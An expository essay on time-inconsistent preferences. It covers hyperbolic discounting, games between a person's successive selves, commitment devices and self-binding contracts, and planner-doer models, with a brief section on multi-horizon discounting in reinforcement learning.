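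Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the hyperbola without assuming any risk that the reward will be lost. Their agent is perfectly patient but finds distant pleasures hard to imagine. She forms an unbiased but noisy estimate of how much she will enjoy a reward, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay. She also has a prior belief about how enjoyable rewards of that kind usually are.

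A good forecaster trusts a noisy estimate less and moves it towards the prior. If the prior has a mean of zero and a variance of v, and each day of delay adds noise with a variance of n, the best forecast multiplies the estimate by:

v/(v + nD) = 1/(1 + (n/v)D)

The ratio of noise to prior variance takes the place of k. If this ratio is 1 per day, her average forecasts of the 60 and the 100 match the values for k = 1 in the table, and on average she reverses her choice. Because she is perfectly patient, the 100 is better for her. She makes the mistake at the later date, when she can judge the 60 perfectly but still finds the 100 hard to imagine.

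Such an agent doesn't want to bind herself, because she expects to be better informed later. A clearer view of the future would help her, so Gabaix and Laibson predict that people will be more patient when they have more experience of a choice or more time to think about it. They cite an experiment in which people who had to wait an hour before dividing up some work divided it more patiently. In another experiment, monkeys discounted by about 10% a second in an abstract computer task but very little when the same delays were part of a foraging task. A curve with one fixed k would not explain that difference.

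The theory is less convincing for stated sums of money, where there is little to imagine. It also depends on the mean of the prior. When the mean is above zero, a reward that is positive but worse than average becomes more attractive with delay, because the forecast moves up towards the mean.

### Artificial agents with many horizons

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. It usually discounts future rewards exponentially, by a factor γ (gamma) per step, because this allows a convenient shortcut called the Bellman equation. In this equation, the value of a situation is the reward now plus γ times the value of the next one. The shortcut doesn't work with hyperbolic discounting, because the discount factor changes with delay.

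Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, got round this by running Sozou's derivation in terms of γ, which equals e^(−λ):

1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ) γ^t dγ, where w(γ) = (1/k) × γ^(1/k − 1)

The integral runs from zero to one. The program uses the ordinary shortcut to learn a separate value for each of many γs, then adds the values, weighted by w(γ). When k is 1, all the weights are equal.

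They first tested the method in a small environment called Pathworld, where an agent chooses once among several paths, with larger rewards at the end of longer ones. Each episode has a hidden hazard drawn from an exponential distribution. When the agent's k matched the true one, its average squared error in valuing the paths was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ tested. With k at twice the true value, the error rose to 0.493, still below that of the best exponential, but at half the true value it was 0.814, which was worse. Since the agent chose only once, the experiment could not produce a preference reversal.

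Fedus and colleagues then added the method to Rainbow, an established game-playing program, and improved its results on 14 of 19 Atari games. A version that learned all the values but chose actions using only one exponentially discounted value did nearly as well, so the benefit came mostly from learning over several horizons rather than from hyperbolic choice.

Later work, *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026), replaces fixed hyperbolic weights with a program that learns which horizons to favour in each situation. In small grid worlds, the program adapted to three successive tasks, but in the third task five runs settled on poorly suited discount factors. The paper also cites recent neuroscience suggesting that different dopamine neurons encode value over different timescales, so a brain might produce a hyperbola by combining exponentials. An agent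 that applied the same weights at every step would still reverse its choices. To stay consistent, as Sozou's survivor does, it would have to multiply each weight by γ^τ after τ steps, which would shift weight towards the longer horizons as it survived.

### Are the reversals rational?

Uncertainty can make the hyperbolic curve rational, but it can justify only some preference reversals. A useful test is whether the agent, when planning, would have paid to prevent the switch. Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird would not have, and neither would Gabaix and Laibson's forecaster. Gabaix and Laibson also note that people buy few arrangements whose only purpose is to restrict themselves. The sophisticated agent who would pay up to 5 to put the 60 out of reach fits neither model, because she already knows what she will choose and objects to it.

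Cheever's case is hard for all of these theories to explain. The bottle was not going to disappear or arrive early. New information might explain why he changed his mind once, but not why his preference changed back every night.

The choice of theory also affects judgements about a person's welfare. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, model borrowers whose patience varies at random and who may expect to be more patient than they turn out to be. In one extreme case, the borrower behaves exactly like a naive agent with beta–delta discounting. Economists who assume present bias conclude that such borrowers consume too early, but Chatterjee and Garrett treat the impatience as a genuine preference and often find that credit contracts make them consume too late.

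Dasgupta and Maskin explain at most where the urge behind the harmful reversals came from. A person who knows that the delay is fixed and the reward is safe has no reason to act on an urge just because it served her animal ancestors well. The evolutionary claim also needs more evidence, since they did not measure how often food comes early for any species. If they are right, animals whose food often ripens or appears early should reverse their choices more than animals whose food arrives on schedule.

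## What do successive selves do without any agreement?

A person who knows that a reward is safe but still expects to change her mind about it has a strategic problem. Economists model it as a game with one player for each date. Each player is the person's self on that date, who knows what the earlier selves did, controls only that date's move, and applies the discount function from that date onwards. Without any agreement, each self predicts what the later selves will do and chooses what is best for her given that prediction.

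### Strotz's theorem and his two responses

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz proved that only exponential discounting keeps the selves in agreement, provided that the weight on a reward depends only on its delay.

Let f(D) be the weight a person gives to a day that is D days away. On Monday, she gives Thursday the weight f(3) and Friday the weight f(4). On Thursday, the weights are f(0) and f(1). Her plans for dividing things between the two days are sure to last only if the ratio of the weights stays the same, so f(4)/f(3) must equal f(1)/f(0). The same holds for every other pair of neighbouring days. Each extra day must therefore multiply the weight by the same fraction, δ, so f(D) = δ^D.

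The theorem doesn't cover weights attached to calendar dates. In Strotz's example, someone who values champagne more on September 26 because it is his birthday gives that date extra weight all year, so the weight causes no reversal. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) show that a group's preferences can likewise be time consistent if it doesn't restart its discounting from each new present.

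According to Strotz, an agent who foresees her own inconsistency can respond in two ways. One is precommitment, removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his own salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this meant forgoing some interest on the money. He thought people would bind themselves far more often if they were sure of their future tastes and opportunities, but uncertainty makes it valuable to keep options open.

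The other response is consistent planning, in which the agent looks for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow." For someone spreading a fixed stock of goods over time, Strotz concluded that this is the plan an exponential discounter would choose, with a discount rate equal to the steepness of the agent's true curve at zero delay. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per day initially falls at a rate of 1 per day, so an agent with that curve would plan as if each additional day of delay, however distant, reduced a reward's value to 37% of what it was the day before. Her plan is consistent, but it reflects none of the patience she feels about the distant future.

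Strotz got this result by letting each self commit herself over a very short interval. He mentioned a version in which each self controls only her own period, but did not finish it. Later economists mostly use that version.

### Four films

O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, work through a small game of this kind. A cinema is showing a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next Saturday, a great one the week after, and a Johnny Depp film in the fourth week, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to the agent. She is a beta–delta discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, so she halves the value of anything that isn't immediate, however long the delay. Each week she can act or wait, but she can't commit in advance to a week.

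Suppose first that she has a coupon for one film. An exponential discounter with the same δ would wait for the film worth 13. A naive agent plans to do the same, and she does wait through the first two weeks, because she values the later film at half of 13, or 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. In the third week she sees the great film instead, because it is worth 8.

The sophisticated agent reasons by backward induction, working out what her last self would do, then what the self before that would do knowing this, and so on back to the present. Her third self will take the 8 rather than wait for the 13, so her second self will compare 5 now with half of 8 and take the 5. Her first self therefore compares 3 now with half of 5, and sees the mediocre film.

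Now suppose that she must spend one of the four Saturdays writing a report, and so miss that week's film. The report's reward comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so only the missed film matters. An exponential discounter would write it in the first week and miss the film worth 3. The naive agent puts it off each week, expecting to write it the next, and ends up missing the film worth 13. The sophisticated agent knows that her third self would put it off until the fourth week. Her second self would rather miss the film worth 5 than let that happen, so her first self can see the mediocre film and leave the report to her second self.

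In the table, the first number is the value of the film showing that week, and the second is half the value of the film she expects to see, or miss, if she waits. With the coupon she prefers the larger number, and with the report she prefers the smaller.

| Week | Coupon, naive | Coupon, sophisticated | Report, naive | Report, sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 / 6.5: waits | 3 / 2.5: goes | 3 / 2.5: waits | 3 / 2.5: waits |
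| 2 | 5 / 6.5: waits | 5 / 4: would go | 5 / 4: waits | 5 / 6.5: writes |
| 3 | 8 / 6.5: goes | 8 / 6.5: would go | 8 / 6.5: waits | 8 / 6.5: would wait |
| 4 | | Would go | Writes, missing 13 | Would write |

Foresight leaves the agent 5 worse off with the coupon and 8 better off with the report. In both cases it makes her act sooner. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a task must be done exactly once, a sophisticated agent never acts later than a naive one with the same preferences, because she expects less from waiting. Acting sooner helps her if she tends to put the task off, but usually hurts her if she tends to do it too early.

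Even a slight bias can cause large losses. If no reward or cost exceeds X, a naive agent facing an unpleasant task can lose almost 2X by her own long-run standards, however close β is to 1, because she may put the task off many times at a small loss each time. A sophisticated agent with a pleasant task can also lose almost 2X, through the chain of reasoning that led to the mediocre film. The loss can't exceed X(1 − β)/β, or a ninth of X when β is 0.9, for a naive agent with a pleasant task or a sophisticated agent with an unpleasant one. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn against taking these limits literally. A little uncertainty about later selves might interrupt the chain, and naive people may eventually learn that they procrastinate.

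Foresight can also produce behaviour that looks like the opposite of impatience. In another of their examples, a student would do best to write a paper on Saturday, but she knows she would watch football that day and put the paper off until Sunday. To prevent this, she writes a worse paper on Friday night.

The conclusions also depend on how many times the agent can act. Suppose three successive films are worth 6, 11 and 21, again with β = 0.5. With one coupon, the sophisticated agent sees the first film. With two, she skips it, because her next self can then see the second film and still have a coupon for the third. She sees the best two films, while the naive agent sees the first two. Foresight therefore doesn't always harm people when pleasure is immediate, even in this simple setting.

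### When there is no last self

Backward induction needs a last date to start from. Without one, economists look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies in which each self's move is best for her in every situation that could arise, given what later selves would do. In a Markov equilibrium, each move must also depend only on facts that still affect payoffs, such as how much money is left, and not on how those facts came about.

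A person chooses every evening, forever, whether to drink. Drinking is worth 6 that evening and causes a hangover worth −10 the next day. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, she values an evening's drinking at 6 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.5 when the evening comes. If nothing she does now will affect what she does later, she drinks and so does every later self, which is a Markov equilibrium.

In another equilibrium, she abstains every evening. Each self abstains if all the earlier ones did and drinks if any of them drank, so one drink tonight leads to drinking every evening from then on. Seen from tonight, drinking t evenings from now is worth 0.5 × 0.9^t × (6 − 9), and over all future evenings this adds up to a loss of 13.5. That is more than tonight's gain of 1.5, so she abstains. The threat of drinking every evening is believable in one sense, because a self who expects all the later ones to drink has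 no reason to abstain.

David Laibson studied equilibria of this kind in the 1990s, and Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2013), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, treat them as a model of Ainslie's personal rules. They acknowledge the obvious objection that life is finite. The last self will drink no matter what happened before, so the self before her has no future abstinence to protect and drinks too, and the resolution unravels back to the first evening. They reply, drawing on the theory of repeated games, that cooperation can survive if, for example, players ignore very small gains or there is always some chance, however small, of another round.

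Bernheim and colleagues use the model to ask whether poverty weakens self-control. Their agent is a beta–delta discounter who saves at a fixed rate of return and can't borrow beyond a limit. They chose preferences that give rich and poor the same attitude to saving. If the agent's present bias is moderate, then below some level of wealth she runs down everything she can spend in every equilibrium. Above some higher level, she can keep accumulating indefinitely.

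Part of the explanation is that a poor person has less to lose from a collapse of discipline, so the prospect deters her less. This can't be the whole explanation, because in simulations the worst outcome that a lapse could lead to sometimes becomes milder as wealth rises. Showing that the two thresholds still exist therefore took a longer proof. One implication is that temporary help with saving could have permanent effects. Easier credit would make a lapse more damaging and so easier to resist, but people who still failed to save would fall further into debt. These results are about a model, and they depend on the agent choosing a good equilibrium when one is available.

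Nothing in the theory guarantees that she will. Per Krusell and Anthony Smith showed in 2003 that a saving problem with no end date can have a continuum of equilibria even if each self bases her decision only on her current wealth, so two identical people in identical circumstances might behave differently. Most economists regard this as a defect. Ainslie accepts that a realistic theory will have it, and criticises models that try to predict a single preference from a person's prior incentives.

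### Could the selves forgive a lapse?

The threat that keeps the drinker sober is weak because her later selves would all gain by not carrying it out. Suppose she drinks one evening anyway. The next evening, her strategy has her drink for ever, which she values at 1.5 − 13.5 = −12. She would get zero if she and all the later selves went back to abstaining, and every later self would make the same comparison. But if the first self expects them to forget the lapse, she loses nothing by drinking, and each of the others can reason in the same way.

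Two firms that threaten each other with a price war face the same difficulty, because once the war starts both would rather make peace. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the parties would never jointly want to replace it. Asheim (1997), in *Individual and Collective Time-Consistency*, argues that Strotz's problem of consistent planning also needs a stricter test than subgame perfection, and proposes one concept for both individuals and groups. The difficulty may be greater for a single person, because she can change her plan without having to reach an agreement with anyone else.

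Kocherlakota (1996), in *Reconsideration-proofness*, proposed a test for one person with an infinite horizon. Roughly, an equilibrium passes if it is worth the same to the current self whatever happened before, and if no other equilibrium with that property is worth more. No self then has a reason to abandon the plan and start again. Permanent relapse fails because it is worth −12 after a lapse and zero otherwise.

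A milder threat can pass this test. Suppose that after any evening of drinking, she drinks the next evening with probability 5/9 and otherwise goes back to abstaining. On the evening of a lapse, the expected loss from later relapses is exactly 1.5, which cancels the gain from drinking. Each self expects zero whatever happened before, so none would gain by disregarding past lapses. But each self is also indifferent between drinking and abstaining, so a temptation slightly stronger than she had allowed for would make her drink.

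The test is harder to apply when the selves hand down something that changes, such as savings, and later theorists found such cases in which no equilibrium passes it. The objection still matters for the poverty model, where the most severe response to a lapse is one period of heavy spending followed by a return to discipline. The self who does the spending gets the lowest value possible in any equilibrium, so she too would prefer a fresh start.

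### Whose preferences count?

We need a standard of what is good for the agent with the coupon before we can say that foresight harmed her, and her selves disagree about that standard. Strotz called the individual over time "an infinity of individuals" and compared her to a family of brothers who take turns controlling an estate. Economists usually judge a consumer's welfare by her own preferences, but he thought this principle was meaningless when those preferences keep changing.

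One answer is the Pareto criterion, under which an outcome is better only if every self prefers it, or at least none objects. By this criterion, the sophisticated agent's choice of the mediocre film is worse than the 13, since all four of her selves prefer the 13, including the first, who values it at 6.5. But the criterion can't rank the naive agent's 8 below the 13, because her third self prefers the 8. O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore consider it too demanding. They instead judge every outcome by the preferences of an imagined self before the first week, who has no choice to make and gives all later weeks equal weight. By this long-run standard, the outcomes are worth 13, 8, 5 and 3.

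The long-run standard assumes that the pull of the present is a mistake. Shefrin and Thaler show that a change of preference doesn't establish this. At three in the afternoon, a man prefers fish for dinner, but at dinner time he prefers meat. If he shops at three, he can't tell from the reversal alone which to buy. Another man always orders too much in restaurants because he is hungry and the food smells good. He has reason to order in advance because he regards his preference at the restaurant as distorted. Shefrin and Thaler argue that binding oneself is rational only if the earlier preference is in some sense the right one.

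Strotz suggested trusting a person's judgement about how to divide her resources between dates at least a couple of years away, and worrying about decisions that bring immediate pleasure but leave her worse off later. He offered this as a practical rule and thought the ethical question might be unanswerable.

The long-run standard is also less clear for hyperbolic discounters than for beta–delta ones. Removing β from the beta–delta formula leaves an ordinary exponential discounter, who may still have good reason to prefer 100 now to 101 in fifty years. A hyperbolic curve has no separate penalty to remove, so one has to consider the choice well in advance. But far enough in advance, a hyperbolic discounter prefers the 101 even if it comes five hundred years after the 100. Few people would accept that preference as the measure of their own good, so someone has to decide how far in advance the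 impartial self should judge, which the discount curve doesn't determine.

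## How do people bind their future selves?

People act against their own later preferences even without an agreed standard of welfare. A student who expects to sleep through her alarm puts the clock across the room the night before, while she still wants to get up. The clock is a commitment device, a tool for what Strotz called precommitment. It works regardless of what her later selves expect of one another, whereas the drinker who abstained for fear of permanent relapse relied on such expectations.

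### Schelling's egonomics

Thomas Schelling, the economist who compared a smoker to two different people, had worked mainly on bargaining, deterrence and arms control before he studied self-control. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, described a corporate dining room that took lunch orders by telephone at about 9:30, when customers had just eaten breakfast and food tempted them least. He thought the "straight" one of a person's two rival selves may be in command most of the time, but the wayward one can spoil the plan by taking control only occasionally.

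Two years later, Schelling's *The intimate contest for self-command* gave an example from his childhood. After seeing a film about Antarctic exploration, he decided to toughen himself by sleeping with one blanket too few. A warm boy made this decision at bedtime, but a cold boy woke in the night, cursed the decision and resolved to put the blanket back the next day. The warm boy was always the one who went to bed, though, so he removed the blanket again each time.

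A person can expect her preferences to change without this kind of conflict. If she expects to want a film tonight, she will normally book a hotel room with a television, because she treats her future wishes as her own and plans to satisfy them. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, is concerned only with the guest who expects the same wish but asks for a room without a television because she wants to frustrate it.

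*Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* (Schelling, 1984) collects the tactics such people use. The table groups some of these tactics by what they change.

| What changes | Examples |
|---|---|
| The options | Keep no liquor or sleeping pills in the house; throw the car keys into the dark |
| The price of giving in | Owe $100 to a politician you despise for any cigarette smoked without a day's notice |
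| Who decides | Let someone else hold the car keys |
| The time of the choice | Shop for food right after breakfast |
| What leads up to temptation | Avoid the coffee or alcohol that makes a cigarette irresistible |
| The clarity of the limit | Allow no exceptions |

Many of these tactics also work on other people. Schelling compared a total ban on cigarettes to a total ban on nuclear weapons in battle, which is easier to enforce than graduated limits. Both opponents and smokers can erode such limits little by little. Schelling once allowed himself tobacco only after the evening meal, then ate token sandwiches on the way home from skiing so that he could smoke.

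The comparison between a person's selves and separate people has limits. A doctor could frighten a patient by claiming that the next cigarette will kill him, but the patient can't easily tell himself the same lie and believe it. Two rivals can meet and negotiate, but the smoking self and the abstaining self are never present together. Schelling doubts that there is any referee above them. He imagines each self hiring a lawyer, so that the lawyers could reach a bargain for them.

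Some tactics work even though the person could easily cheat. For example, a smoker may let herself smoke whenever she likes, as long as she waits three hours after deciding to. Knowing that a cigarette is never more than three hours away prevents panic, and she nearly always changes her mind before the time is up. Schelling admitted he could not explain how the two selves collude in this. Nothing outside her enforces the wait, so it resembles the personal rules Ainslie studies.

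Schelling also doubted that impatience explains the conflict. He thought that explaining why someone furiously scratches a rash would take a discount rate of about 100% an hour, which compounds to an absurd figure over a year. This objection works well against exponential discounting but less well against Ainslie's hyperbolic curve. If a reward's value halves with every hour of delay, a reward a day away is worth about one seventeen-millionth of its full value. A hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per hour also halves the value for the first hour of delay, but still values a reward a day away at one twenty-fifth.

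### What counts as binding oneself?

The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. He defines self-binding as making one decision now to increase the chance of carrying out another later. The first decision must set off some process in the outside world, and it must be easier to make than the second would have been on its own. Ulysses meets these conditions because he can easily order his crew to tie him up while the island is still out of earshot, and the ropes then hold him whatever he wants. A private resolution doesn't count as self-binding because it sets off no outside process. *Ulysses’ will*, a philosophical analysis of the episode, likewise counts the use of external constraints as self-control but not as willpower.

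Elster originally treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but he changed his mind after the historian Jens Arup Seip objected that people in politics only ever try to bind others. A majority that makes a rule ordinary votes can't change is restraining its opponents and successors. The same objection applies to one person if her momentary selves really are separate players, because Monday's self is then restraining somebody else on Thursday and needs a justification for doing so.

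Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional claim that people commit themselves while calm to prevent emotional decisions later. Constitutions fit this claim badly because people often write them during a crisis.

### Pigeons and rats

An animal can bind itself without any idea of a future self. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, ten pigeons could peck a red key for a little food immediately, or leave it alone and get more food after a delay. Most of the birds pecked it on more than 95% of trials. Ainslie then let them peck a green key earlier in the trial, which stopped the red key from appearing, so they had to wait for the larger reward. Three of the ten pecked the green key consistently. They didn't peck it when doing so left the red key available, so they weren't simply drawn to the colour.

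Two years earlier, Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green had shown that whether pigeons commit themselves depends on how far off the rewards are. The pigeons could choose a path that led only to a large delayed reward, or one that later let them choose between that reward and a smaller, sooner one. When the rewards were close, they kept the choice open and then took the small reward, but when the rewards were further off, they took the path that removed the choice.

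In 1983, Marvin Deluty and colleagues found the reverse pattern with electric shocks. Rats put off a brief shock that was about to happen, even though this meant a longer one later, but they committed themselves to the brief early shock if they could decide far enough ahead. The example of the 60 and the 100 gives the same result with the signs reversed. When a shock of 60 is immediate, it counts as −60 and a shock of 100 a day later counts as −50, so the agent chooses the later shock. Three days earlier, they count as −15 and −20, so she prefers the smaller, earlier one.

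These experiments support the hyperbolic account of why anyone would want fewer options. They provide less evidence about how often animals use commitment, since seven of Ainslie's ten pigeons never learned to use it reliably.

### Deadlines, savings and cigarettes

In a study published in 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested whether people would restrict themselves for no reward. Fifty-one professionals on an executive course at MIT chose their own deadlines for three short papers, and lost 1% of a paper's grade for each day it was late. An early deadline brought no advantage except pressure to work, so someone who trusted herself should have set all three deadlines for the last day. On average, the students set the first deadline about six weeks before the course ended. They still got lower grades than students in another section of the course, whose teacher imposed evenly spaced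 deadlines.

Ariely and Wertenbroch had not assigned students to the two sections at random, but they did randomly assign participants in a second study, in which people proofread three texts for pay. Those with imposed, evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors, followed by those who set their own deadlines and then those with a single final deadline. People wanted commitment and benefited from it, but chose less of it than would have helped them most. When Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman later offered students self-imposed deadlines for other tasks, many took them, but the deadlines didn't raise the number of tasks completed.

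Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this idea at a bank in the Philippines. They offered 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount the client chose. It paid no more interest than an ordinary account, yet 202 clients, or 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all clients offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control group. Women who were more impatient about the present than about the future in a survey were especially likely to accept, as theory predicts for people who foresee their own impatience.

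In a third trial, also in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account in which they would deposit money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed lost it to charity. Only 11% of smokers accepted. The offer raised the share of smokers who passed the test by 3 percentage points, and a similar difference remained in a surprise test six months later. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, about a quarter of them quit because of the contract. But about two thirds of those who signed up failed the test and lost their deposits.

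### Contracts that make people worse off

A commitment device helps only if it is strong enough. Suppose the agent choosing between 60 now and 100 tomorrow thinks her k will be 0.8 per day, but it will be 1. She expects to value the 100 at about 56 when the time comes, so she signs a contract that charges her 5 for taking the 60. She then values the 100 at only 50, so she takes the 60, pays the penalty and ends up with 55, which is 5 less than she would have had without the contract. A fully naive agent would never have signed, and a fully sophisticated one would have chosen a penalty of more than 10.

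Anett John studied savers in the Philippines who chose both a schedule of regular deposits and the penalty for missing one. Average savings rose considerably, but 55% of those who signed up defaulted and paid the penalty. People who seemed fully aware of their inconsistency were less likely to sign up, perhaps because they saw that the penalties were too weak for them. A programme can therefore raise average savings while harming most of the people who join it.

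Some people who accept these contracts may not want commitment at all. In a study published in 2022, Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered 1,248 gym members a choice between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym a minimum number of times in four weeks. Many chose the conditional payment, and it made them exercise more. The experimenters also offered a contract that paid only if members stayed below a certain number of visits. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often, although hardly anyone could need both. When the experimenters told members how far people overestimate their future attendance, demand for the contracts fell. It should have risen if people were using the contracts to control a bias they understood.

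This weakens the case that every accepted contract was one self's attempt to control another, and the doubt extends to some contracts in the earlier trials. The Philippine savings result is harder to attribute to confusion, because acceptance there was related to inconsistent answers about patience, while in the gym study it had little relation to measures of inconsistency.

Laibson (2018) points out in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* that behavioural economists designed most of the devices used in commitment experiments, and that few participants would pay for them. Outside experiments, he finds only a short list of products and habits whose sole purpose is restriction, such as software that blocks websites and alarm clocks that jump off the nightstand. He himself deleted a chess program from his tablet. Naivety and the value of flexibility, which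 Strotz pointed out, may each make commitment unpopular. One exception is Frank Schilbach's study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in India, most of whom gave up substantial payments to give themselves incentives to stay sober.

Yet the same people live under constant restrictions. Universities set attendance rules and intermediate deadlines, and employers require progress reports and fixed hours, though neither advertises them. Laibson explains this without assuming that anyone wants to be bound. A worker who chooses an employer because its past employees did well will tend to join one that makes people work, even if she has no idea that she needs discipline. Firms also have other reasons to set deadlines, such as coordinating several people's work, so the rules alone are not evidence that workers benefit from being bound.

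### Why a vow has no standing in law

The law lets people make binding promises to others but not to themselves. Whoever receives a promise can release the person who made it, so someone who promises herself never to smoke can release herself whenever she wants a cigarette. Similarly, a weight-loss camp can't legally hold a guest who asks to leave, even if she signed an agreement on arrival to be kept there. Schelling found this a striking gap, because contract law rests on the idea that freedom includes the freedom to bind oneself. People can get around this limit only by involving someone else who has an interest in holding them to the commitment. A young man who wants discipline can join the army, which will hold him to his enlistment for its own reasons.

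Schelling considered how the state might enforce such vows, for example by barring people from casinos at their own request. Missouri did something similar in 1996, when it let gamblers add themselves to a list and made it trespassing for them to enter a casino afterwards.

Schelling also saw several dangers in legally enforceable vows. Nobody has a natural interest in enforcing a vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, so the state would have to pay informers. Circumstances change, and a smoker who has sworn off cigarettes may learn that he is dying of something else and no longer has a reason to abstain. The worst drinker might make his vow first and use the law to protect his supply of alcohol. Schelling was most persuaded by the objection that powerful people would demand "voluntary" vows from weak ones. He cited a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother convicted of welfare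 fraud if she agreed to be sterilized. In the end he favoured cautious experiments, preferably without government enforcement.

### Psychiatric self-binding

The most developed form of legal self-binding is the self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, in which a patient with a mental illness writes while she is well that doctors should treat her during a future episode even if she then refuses. Someone with bipolar disorder might list the signs that she is becoming manic, such as sleeping very little and spending recklessly. She might also name the treatment she wants and the people who should confirm the signs. Doctors could then treat her before she lost her job or savings.

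In an online survey published in 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues asked people with bipolar disorder in the UK about self-binding directives. Of the 565 who explained their views in their own words, 463 (82%) were in favour, and 411 of these gave as their main reason that their thinking becomes distorted when they are unwell. Another 65 rejected the idea. Some of them worried about how it would work in practice, some thought that what they want when unwell is also valid, and some objected on human rights grounds. The respondents chose to take part, so the 82% may not represent patients in general, and few of them could have experienced what they were judging.

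The law on self-binding directives varies by jurisdiction. The Netherlands has recognised them by statute since 2008, but a court must still authorise compulsory treatment at the time. Washington State lets people make a directive that they can't revoke while they lack capacity, and use it to consent in advance to up to fourteen days in hospital. In England and Wales, the Mental Health Act 2025 provides for "advance choice documents", which clinicians will have to consider. The government is bringing the Act into force in stages. A document asking for detention will not make it lawful unless the patient also meets the usual legal criteria.

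### Which self should win?

Pelc (2026) asks in *Ulysses Unbound* how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. Deciding first isn't enough to earn a self that trust, because the warm boy always decided before the cold boy and it is not obvious that he was right. Another suggestion is to obey the self whose wishes the person will later be grateful for. Schelling tests this with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while a blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop even though he understands what is at stake, but afterwards he bears them no grudge.

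Schelling first thought this was an easy case, but came to doubt that Ahab's gratitude proves anything. Ahab is not in pain when he agrees beforehand or gives thanks afterward. If his other leg also needed burning, he might take back his thanks for fear that the sailors would do it again. Schelling concludes that he can't weigh an hour of agony against years of life for himself any better than if the agony and the years belonged to different people. He says that he sides with the Ahab who wants to live, but that he hasn't worked out which outcome is better. He is also suspicious of judgments about the sleeper who ignores her alarm, since people write about such cases only when they are awake.

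Elster instead treated the planning self as the authentic one, because he observed that the self who wants to stop drinking typically plans ahead and arranges obstacles, while the self who wants to drink thinks only of the present.

In *Self-Constraint versus Self-Liberation*, the economist Tyler Cowen (1991) disputes the asymmetry. He criticises what he calls the command view, in which self-management means getting an impulsive self to obey a rule-following one. He cites Robert Merton's study of radio appeals for war bonds in the Second World War, in which some listeners telephoned at once to commit themselves before their enthusiasm faded. Here the impulsive self did the binding and the cautious self had to pay. Cowen also suggests that someone might take a job that keeps him on call at weekends so that he can't go on alcohol-free camping trips, which would limit his drinking.

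Cowen also doesn't think the rule-following self should always win. Immanuel Kant timed his meals and walks to the minute and ordered his servant never to let him sleep past five, however much he begged. His biographer thought these rules eventually came to control him. Cowen believes people need some impulsiveness for enjoyment and creativity, and that occasional cheating can keep a diet from collapsing. He acknowledges that he relies on argument and anecdote, and the camping example could just as well describe an ambitious employee. But the war-bond callers refute the idea that only the prudent self makes plans, and without that idea Elster's test can't identify the authentic self. The callers also don't fit the discount curve, since they bound themselves to an immediate sacrifice they expected to regret later.

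Schelling suggests that both selves may be authentic. If so, an outsider has to divide benefits fairly between them rather than identify the real one. Schelling gives no general rule for this, but some of his cases are easier than others. In one, a victim faces thirty minutes of severe pain and can press a button to stop it after five, but then has to go through it again every day until he endures the full thirty. A friend who disconnected the button would plainly help him. Stopping early only leads to more of the same pain, so unlike in Ahab's case, nobody has to compare pain with something else.

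The patient with bipolar disorder has a different advantage over Ahab. She may have lived through several episodes and recoveries, so she knows both states when she writes her directive. She can also give evidence that her judgement fails during episodes, such as beliefs about her finances that turned out to be false. This justifies overriding what she says when she is ill better than gratitude alone would, but it doesn't justify overriding a dieter who understands the facts and has decided that thinness isn't worth the trouble.

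A compulsory delay can help where no such evidence exists. It lets a person change her mind but keeps a wish that disappears within hours from taking effect. This would protect someone from a rash marriage without binding her for life. In Schelling's hardest case, a patient begs every night to be allowed to die and is relieved every noon that nobody listened. A delay would not settle that case, because both wishes come back however long the delay is.

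## Is there a planner who controls the momentary selves?

People often resist temptation without any outside enforcement. Someone can keep a bottle in the house for months without opening it. Shefrin and Thaler explained this by adding their far-sighted planner to the series of selves and letting it influence whichever self is acting. This planner is the kind of referee that Schelling doubted exists.

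### One planner and many doers

In Shefrin and Thaler's model, a person has a fixed lifetime income, Y, to spend over several periods. Each period has its own doer, who controls that period's spending and cares only about enjoying it. The planner does no spending but has preferences about spending in all the periods. Since a doer always enjoys spending more, the first one would borrow against all future income and spend the whole of Y. In Strotz's model, by contrast, each self gives some weight to later ones.

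The planner can restrain a doer by limiting his options with a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by changing what he enjoys. Shefrin and Thaler represent the change in enjoyment with a number, θ (theta), which they suggest thinking of as guilt. As θ rises, each extra dollar gives the doer less pleasure, until he would rather stop spending. But guilt also spoils the spending he still does, and the model assumes the planner can't avoid this. The planner therefore adds guilt until the harm to the present doer outweighs the benefit to later ones, who will have more money and need less guilt themselves.

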